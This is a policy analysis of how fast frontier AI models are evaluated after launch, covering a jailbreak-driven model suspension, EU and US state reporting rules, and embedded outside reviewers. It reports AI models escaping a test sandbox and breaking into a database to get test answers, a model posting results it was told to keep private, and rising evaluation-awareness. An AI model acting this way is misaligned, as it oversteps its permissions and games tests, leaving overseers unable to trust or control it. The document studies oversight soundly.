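| Model | Who | What they examined | Time after launch |
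|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Epoch AI | Real work tasks | About 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon | Safeguards | 2 days or less |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SemiAnalysis | Skill in 11 fields | 9 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mowshowitz | Behaviour in use | 10 days |

The table leaves out evaluators with early access, whose safety results can appear on launch day. How quickly other evaluators get results depends on what they are testing. One working attack is enough to show that a safeguard can be bypassed, but showing that a model seldom misbehaves takes many runs.

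One possible source of independent results has also become less useful to the public. In June, administration officials reportedly told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

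Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting it that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. By Thursday 11 June, Amazon had also raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, and it remains unclear whether the company was testing Fable on its own initiative or at the government's request.

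Accounts of the next day conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites officials who said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or take the model down, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). A 90-minute deadline could have followed a day of calls, but the claim of no earlier warning is hard to reconcile with the officials' account.

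At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

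Anthropic considered the flaw narrow. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that no frontier company could launch anything if a single narrow bypass were enough for a recall. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

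In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though the basis for this suspicion was unclear and Anthropic disputed it. The Center for AI Safety gave a stronger argument for concern. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily get around them, the public version might be dangerous too.

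On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this bypass. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same code, an attacker gains little by getting it from Fable 5. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, and officials could not quickly tell whether the same method would lead to something worse. Most of the evidence also came from the company whose product was at stake. Even so, restricting access by nationality was a poor response to a flaw that users of any nationality could exploit.

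The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

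Fable 5 had been public for three days and was offline for 19. Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A tester can start on the first criterion within hours by giving the same task to older models. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a comparison before the launch, they could have argued about its results on 11 June instead of over the following two weeks.

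### Hosted models and released weights

Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. If a problem emerges after launch, Anthropic can therefore still add a filter, send some requests to a weaker model, close particular accounts or withdraw the model altogether. The suspension showed that withdrawal can take less than five hours.

Withdrawing a model does not take back the code and advice it has already given people. It stops competitors from collecting more outputs to train their own models, but they keep the outputs they already have. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety.

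Investigating past misuse also has a time limit. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. If a tester reports a bypass two days after launch, the company can search everything since the release. By day 60, it may have deleted the data from the first month. A slow independent review is therefore less useful, even if the flaw it finds can still be fixed.

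Far less can be undone after the release of an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can download and run them. A website can remove its copy and a cloud company can stop offering the model, but nobody can take back the copies already downloaded.

The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are an example. The April critics ran into the Pro problem while working on an independent safety evaluation of one of them, Kimi K2.5. Such an evaluation can warn defenders, lead some companies not to host the model and influence the next version, but it can't bring about anything like the suspension of Fable 5. A later version, Kimi K2.7, was among the models that reproduced both the findings in Amazon's report and the demonstration. For those tasks, at least, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could get most of the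 same help elsewhere.

Open-weight models, however, are much easier to test thoroughly. An evaluator can retrain the model, inspect its internal calculations, remove its refusals and keep the exact version for as long as necessary. Outsiders can rarely do any of this with closed models. Independent testers can therefore learn the most after launch about open-weight models, even though a late finding can change the least for them. A developer could reduce this problem by offering a new open-weight model only as a hosted service for a few weeks, then publishing the weights once outsiders had tested it.

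Findings about closed models can also give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September. If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match it around March or April 2027, a rough estimate that defenders can use to prepare.

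### Bounties and staged access

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI started one with GPT-5.5 for universal jailbreaks, open to researchers it invited or whose applications it accepted (Mowshowitz, *GPT 5.5*). Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, as it prepared to restore Fable 5. The programme accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks, universal or not. A bounty limited to universal jailbreaks would give outsiders no reason to report a narrow bypass like Amazon's. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

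Both programmes find flaws in models that people are already using. Staged access can reveal some of those flaws before wider release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations before most subscribers. For some models, the restricted stage has no announced end. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI limits the model to approved security customers.

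A small group will miss things that the public finds. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of discovering a particular flaw during the preview. Fifty participants would then have about a 40% chance of finding it, and 500 would have a 99% chance. Trusted partners may also just use the model for their own work and never attack it. Paying a bounty for flaws found during the preview would give them a reason to try, and the developer could fix those flaws before the public release.

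Fable 5 might have benefited from a restricted preview. Sacks described the organisation that found the flaw as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which is the kind of organisation that takes part in previews. It needed at most two days to find the flaw. A week of restricted access would have taken one of the 12 weeks before Fable 5.1 replaced the model, while the suspension took almost three. The government might still have objected to the flaw, but Anthropic could have worked on a fix without cutting off hundreds of millions of users.

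## What the law requires at a launch, and by when

A developer that offers a restricted preview, or gives outside evaluators four weeks with a model, does so mostly by choice. But the European Union and California already require developers to document how they assessed a new model's risks, and New York and Illinois add their own rules from January 2027. None of them requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before launching a model.

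| Where | Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice) | Model report | New model on the EU market | Launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU | Updated report | Deliberate change that undermines the case for accepting the risk | Finished before the changed model goes on sale | AI Office |
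| EU | Periodic update | Model is among the company's most capable | Every six months, with exceptions | AI Office |
| EU | Incident report | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California | Transparency report | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Launch | Public |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use | Company has assessed those risks | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
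| California | Incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident report | Reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
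| Illinois, from 2027 | Incident report | As in New York | As in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent audit | Large frontier developer | Yearly; published within 30 days of receipt | Public, with redactions |

### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code a voluntary tool. Developers can show compliance in other ways, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

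A company that signs the Code completes a full risk assessment before launch and sends a model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must include some things system cards often lack, such as at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Mowshowitz wanted something similar from Anthropic when he asked what score in its biology trials would have changed its decision. The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

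The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and promptly receives an interim report. The interim report has to justify the decision to go ahead and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results and the outside evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument with little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If it had used the whole allowance, the full report would have been due on 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 replaced Fable 5.1 as the company's leading model.

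### Updates and similar models

After launch, the company has to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk has materially weakened. The European Commission's examples include a material change in capability from further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. The last example fits OpenAI's Pro models well. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. However, the company decides whether a change is material, as it does under its own safety framework.

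The Code also calls for an updated report every six months on each of a company's most capable models. This rule adds little when flagships arrive every ten weeks. The update for a model launched in week 0 would fall due in week 26, when two newer flagships are on sale and a third is four weeks away. The Code waives the update if a more capable model is less than a month away, so the company could skip it even if the old model still counted among its most capable.

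A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It judges this separately for each risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the older one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
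- The company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators for that risk. This is a delta review with written conditions. Under those conditions, Anthropic would have had to argue that Claude Opus 5's small gains over Mythos 5 on some biology tests didn't matter.

The older model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. This should stop a company from clearing a chain of models by comparing each one only with the one before it. But if the older model turns out not to be a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and at the current pace it would launch two more flagships in that time.

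### Twenty business days

In an appendix on the resources that evaluation teams need, the European Commission's Code requires that both internal and outside teams have enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company could defend a shorter window for a simple test that an evaluator has run many times, but it would find it much harder to defend the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

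The model report has to describe the access and resources that evaluators received, so the AI Office can find out about a short testing window, but usually only at launch or later, when the lost time is hard to recover. A company may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. If a company ran such a call and then allowed 20 business days for testing, this would take eight of the ten weeks between flagships. A standing arrangement with evaluators would save the four weeks spent on the call.

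After the launch, signatories also have to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this access rule too.

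The AI Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin in August 2026. If they began on schedule, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have launched six flagship models since then, starting with Fable 5.1. Four months is too short to judge how strictly the AI Office will interpret words like "adequate" and "appropriate".

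### California: publish at launch

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy such a model. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties were involved. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

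SB 53 doesn't specify any tests (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). A company that ran few tests and used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply, as long as it hadn't promised more in its own safety framework.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal deployment doesn't count. A preview for trusted partners who use the model in their own work probably does, so the report would be due on the first day of the preview.

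A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a report, but the California Legislature did not define the term. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification counts as substantial. If a framework sets a high threshold, the company can release several updates or a Pro version without a new report. A reviewer who finds a product without a card should check the developer's rule before calling the omission a violation.

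A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries could cover models like the three that Anthropic kept for its own staff. They are exempt from public records requests, so outside reviewers won't see them.

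The incident rules are narrower than they sound. A critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring this out and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

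Based on what is publicly known, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 probably met none of these. It fits the EU's categories better, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and calls for an initial report on them within five days.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. Promises that were once voluntary now have legal force, which also gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep using hard-to-enforce words like "material" and "significantly".

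### New York and Illinois

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck compared the amendment bill with SB 53 and found that the two require the same frameworks and nearly identical transparency reports, so a company's existing card should largely serve for both. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York also adopted the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

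The main change for a reviewer is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened, while California gives them 15 days from discovery. New York is also setting up an office to enforce the law, funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office can issue rules, so it could later spell out what an adequate report contains. Gluck explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers ownership and contacts and doesn't address whether a particular model is safe.

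Illinois goes further with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a large developer has to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents but can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive payment that depends on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything similar.

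The audit examines whether the company followed the law and its own framework. The auditor could find that the company skipped tests it had promised, but doesn't have to test a model or decide whether the promised tests were good enough. If a company releases a flagship model every ten weeks, each yearly audit would cover about five flagships, most of which would already have been replaced.

Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's transparency reports become compulsory. American Legal Blogger gives January 2028, while Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says only the framework and audit rules start then. The reporting clause has no separate start date. The date makes little practical difference, because California already requires the same report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

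Illinois adds a small requirement that summaries of risk assessments be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare one launch with the next and could save reviewers many hours. But the law doesn't require companies to keep using the same tests or settings, so software could put scores side by side even when they aren't comparable.

### Requests from the federal government

The federal government has mostly influenced launch timing through requests, as it did with the staged release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected to making that kind of access permanent. In September, companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

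A staged release can give the government and selected partners extra time with a model. But a request for one creates no legal duty, so reviewers can't plan on having the same time at the next launch, and those outside the selected group may get no extra time. The government has also used binding powers, for example to restrict access to Fable 5, but it did so after the launch.

California's SB 53 could make some voluntary commitments enforceable. If a company included a commitment in its published framework and then broke it, the state could seek a penalty. A company would also violate SB 53 if it made a materially false claim about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

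A federal statute could change these requirements. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. California can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its own law, but only if that standard includes independent audits. For a reviewer, the important question is whether a federal bill would add testing time or just replace three sets of state documents with one.

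### Ten weeks under these rules

A hypothetical large company that has signed the EU's Code launches a flagship, model A, in early 2028 and model B ten weeks later. It uses the full 15-day allowance for A's report. It has no standing arrangement with evaluators and gives those it finds for B the full 20 business days. It last sent the states a summary of its internal-use risks in week 0.

| Week | Event | What a reviewer gains |
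|---|---|---|
| 0 | A launches with a system card and an interim EU report | Documents |
| 2 | The company opens a four-week call for evaluators for B | Notice that testing is coming |
| 3 | The AI Office receives the full report on A | A document, seen by the regulator |
| 3 | An outside evaluator reports a flaw in A to the company | Access to A, but publication may have to wait |
| 6 | Evaluators get access to B | **Time: 20 business days before launch** |
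| 9 | The company can no longer delay publication of the flaw in A | A public finding, one week before B replaces A |
| 10 | B launches with its own card and report | Documents |
| 13 | The states receive the next internal-use summary | A confidential document |

The only extra testing time before a launch comes in week 6, and it depends on an example in a voluntary code. The company also needs a nearly finished version of B by then, when its staff may still be dealing with the flaw in A. If B isn't ready until week 8, the company has to shorten the testing, postpone the launch or persuade the AI Office that two weeks were enough.

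Allowing late reports also leaves the AI Office less time to act. Suppose it needs four weeks to examine a report. If it gets the full report at launch, it finishes in week 4 and has six weeks to act while A is still the company's flagship. If the report arrives in week 3, it finishes in week 7 and has three weeks. The Code sets no deadline for the AI Office's own work, so B can launch even if the office is still examining A's report.

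The internal-use summary can come too late to serve as a warning. If staff began using B in week 5, the states might first read about the risks of that use in week 13, three weeks after B went on sale. Incident reports are due much sooner. If the company learned in week 4 that A was involved in a serious cyberattack, it should send the AI Office an initial report within five days.

### Thin paperwork or no paperwork

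Anthropic's old schedule of evaluations every three months lowered the quality of its tests, and legal deadlines could have a similar effect. A launch-day deadline encourages staff to write what they can finish in time. California's law requires only "summaries" of risk assessments from large developers. A company worried about penalties for false statements may also publish fewer claims that outsiders can check.

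There is also a strong case against leaving the timing to companies. Under SB 53, a large developer that released a covered model without a card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now risk a penalty. If Anthropic, Google or OpenAI had delayed its November flagship for four more weeks of outside testing, both rivals would have launched first. When launches are that close together, even a company that values outside testing has a reason to cut it short.

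These arguments mostly concern different kinds of rule. A company can meet a reporting deadline by writing a shorter document, but to meet a minimum testing period it has to start testing earlier or launch later. If the minimum applies to all its rivals, waiting also puts it at less of a disadvantage. The case for a binding testing period therefore seems stronger than the case for more reports. Evaluators could still waste the time. Four weeks would also be too long for a minor update, but the EU's exemption for similar models shows one way to deal with that.

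Companies could bind themselves to such a period now. If a large developer wrote 20 business days of outside testing into its published framework, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company in a close race might still choose to break the promise and pay.

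## Reviewing the company continuously instead of each launch

Even a guaranteed 20 business days of outside testing would come too late for some risks. A company's staff often use a model for weeks or months before its launch, and the model can do harm during that time. Some developers and evaluators have therefore started to review the company as a whole, including its unreleased models and how its staff use them.

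### Harm before launch

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, along with a stronger, unreleased model. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the stronger model or to Sol without its safeguards. A review tied to Sol's launch would have concentrated on what customers could do with it, and the unreleased model would have had no launch review.

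A day before announcing this, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. Among other things, the model had ignored an instruction to keep some test results private and posted them online. The disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event, which is about as long as a flagship model stays current. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this kind of harm to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

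Internal models also help build their successors. In August, Claude led 26% of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. If one of them wrote a faulty test or hid an unfavorable result, this could harm the next model, and a reviewer looking only at that model might never find the cause.

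Some problems are also easier to see during training than afterwards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which remarks showing awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. A model may later stop making such remarks without losing the awareness behind them, so tests of the finished version could miss it. (The paper comes mainly from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and Jacob Charnock also led the earlier paper on levels of access.)

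Companies' rules have tended to focus on release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, applies its risk process to models released outside the company and "in some cases" to internal ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

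State law adds little scrutiny. California's Office of Emergency Services has one AI science adviser to review the confidential summaries of internal risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for what they contain. Transformer reports that an earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it.

### Risk reports on a schedule

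Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it has let METR review unredacted versions of several of its risk reports.

METR's reviews have been more critical than the phrase "consistent with" in a system card suggests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and to the breadth and framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while still far from automating it fully.

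The August report fared better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic launched Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during those 113 days, and Fable 5.2 four days after the review was published.

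Scheduled reports remove the launch-day deadline, but a review of one can still come out after the company has released several more models. This delay matters more for conclusions about what a particular model can do than for conclusions about how the company monitors its agents or makes decisions, because the latter may hold for several models.

METR also publishes its own risk reports. For the first, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models, internal use and monitoring, and shared non-public information. METR did not need the companies to approve the text, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for judging the risk of misaligned behaviour than assessments of one model at launch.

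That seems right, but the interval between reviews matters. METR's first report covered February and March, and the Hugging Face incident happened in July, so even an excellent report could not have described how OpenAI would set up a test that summer.

### Safety cases at each stage

OpenAI spreads its review over a model's development. For GPT-6 Astra, it made separate decisions about limited internal use, wider internal use and public release. It supports its reviews with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe.

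The plan for an outside review that OpenAI commissioned in November shows how such an argument fits together. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
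- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

A weakness in one claim can undermine the others. For example, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if OpenAI could not have detected an attempt, so Apollo would need to know how good the monitors are before relying on their findings.

Writing the argument down in this form also helps with the next model. If OpenAI hasn't changed its monitors, it may be able to reuse some of the evidence about them, after checking that the new model's reasoning is still readable. It needs new evidence about training, because the new model was trained differently. Reviewers can see which parts of the old case the company has carried over, which is often unclear in an ordinary delta review.

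Staged reviews also give a company more chances to stop. A fault that OpenAI finds before wider internal use may set it back a few days, whereas one found the week before launch puts the public launch date at risk. But the company still writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. Outsiders can judge that decision only if they see the evidence, much of which the company never shares.

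### Putting reviewers inside the company

In an embedded assessment, a company gives outside evaluators much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee has, and they usually work in its offices. METR carried out the first at a frontier developer in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did two projects at OpenAI, one investigating the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and the other testing OpenAI's internal safeguards.

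Anthropic's chief executive promised a permanent arrangement in a September essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The details below come from Charnock and colleagues, Mowshowitz, CNA (a Singaporean news outlet), and Global Security Mag (a trade magazine).

| Reviewer | Company and date | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents |
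| METR and Redwood | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Small team, six days on site | Models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher from each | Monitoring of internal agents and limits on what they can do |
| METR | Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people; the company has promised ongoing access | Safety practices and risk |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, signed November 2026 | Six people, four months | Subversion, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
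| METR | OpenAI, signed November 2026 | First phase limited to one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | OpenAI, signed November 2026 | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI, signed November 2026 | Embedded researchers | Models' internal calculations during training |

Both reviews of monitoring found weaknesses that the companies had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them less than 24 hours after METR identified it. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final safeguards. A permanent reviewer could go back and check such fixes.

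The incident review shows how hard it is to estimate how long a review will take. OpenAI planned for two days on site, then invited the evaluators back twice because of limitations in the data, bringing the total to six days. The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They also couldn't question the model involved. In total, they had less time on site than SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, and much more evidence to examine.

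Publication terms vary widely. METR published an account of its March work at Anthropic with some material redacted. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, but METR and Redwood could say how much the redactions mattered. They had less freedom in their review of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

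Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a rule for the new team there that would let the company redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo has a similar rule at OpenAI and will publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will publish some lessons, but it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

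### Fixed, flexible or continuous access

Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths for an embedded assessment. With a fixed period, both sides know how much staff time to set aside, which makes a first agreement easier to reach. But evaluators have to choose the period before they understand the company's systems, and they may not have time to investigate a late discovery. A flexible assessment runs until evaluators have completed specified tests or answered each question with enough confidence. This works better for an unfamiliar subject, but it needs a maximum length or clear stopping rules.

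Under both arrangements, outside review stops when the evaluators leave. If they finish in March and the company gives its agents new tools in April, nobody outside the company will know whether the March findings still hold. Evaluators with continuous access can check. They also learn the company's systems once, instead of at the start of every visit, and can begin investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract.

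The paper by Charnock and colleagues recommends continuous access, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would control the text and say whether redactions affected their conclusions. The company would publish a reply stating which recommendations it would adopt and when. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Where continuous access isn't possible yet, the paper suggests regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

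Quarterly reports would still miss some flagships. If a flagship launches every ten weeks and a report comes out every 13, about 77% of flagships (10 ÷ 13) would have a report published while they were the newest model. Roughly one in four would be replaced first. The gap is smaller for the company than for the public, because the evaluators could warn the company at any time. A short public notice at each launch, stating whether the last report's conclusions still held, would narrow the gap for the public.

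The closest precedents are in nuclear power and banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. Both industries handle secrets and can do great harm if they fail, and they have operated with on-site inspectors for decades.

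These precedents support the practical case for continuous access better than they support the current agreements. A resident inspector works for a regulator and has legal powers, whereas METR and Apollo have access only with the companies' permission. A nuclear plant also changes slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays accurate for years. An evaluator at an AI company has to keep relearning the systems, which makes a permanent presence more useful but also more expensive.

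### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

METR's largest published review of this kind lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A small team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic treats this work as separate from the embedded evaluators it has promised, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's access to internal systems had limits. But the review covered the whole company for almost three months, so it is a good test of whether deep access lets reviewers keep up.

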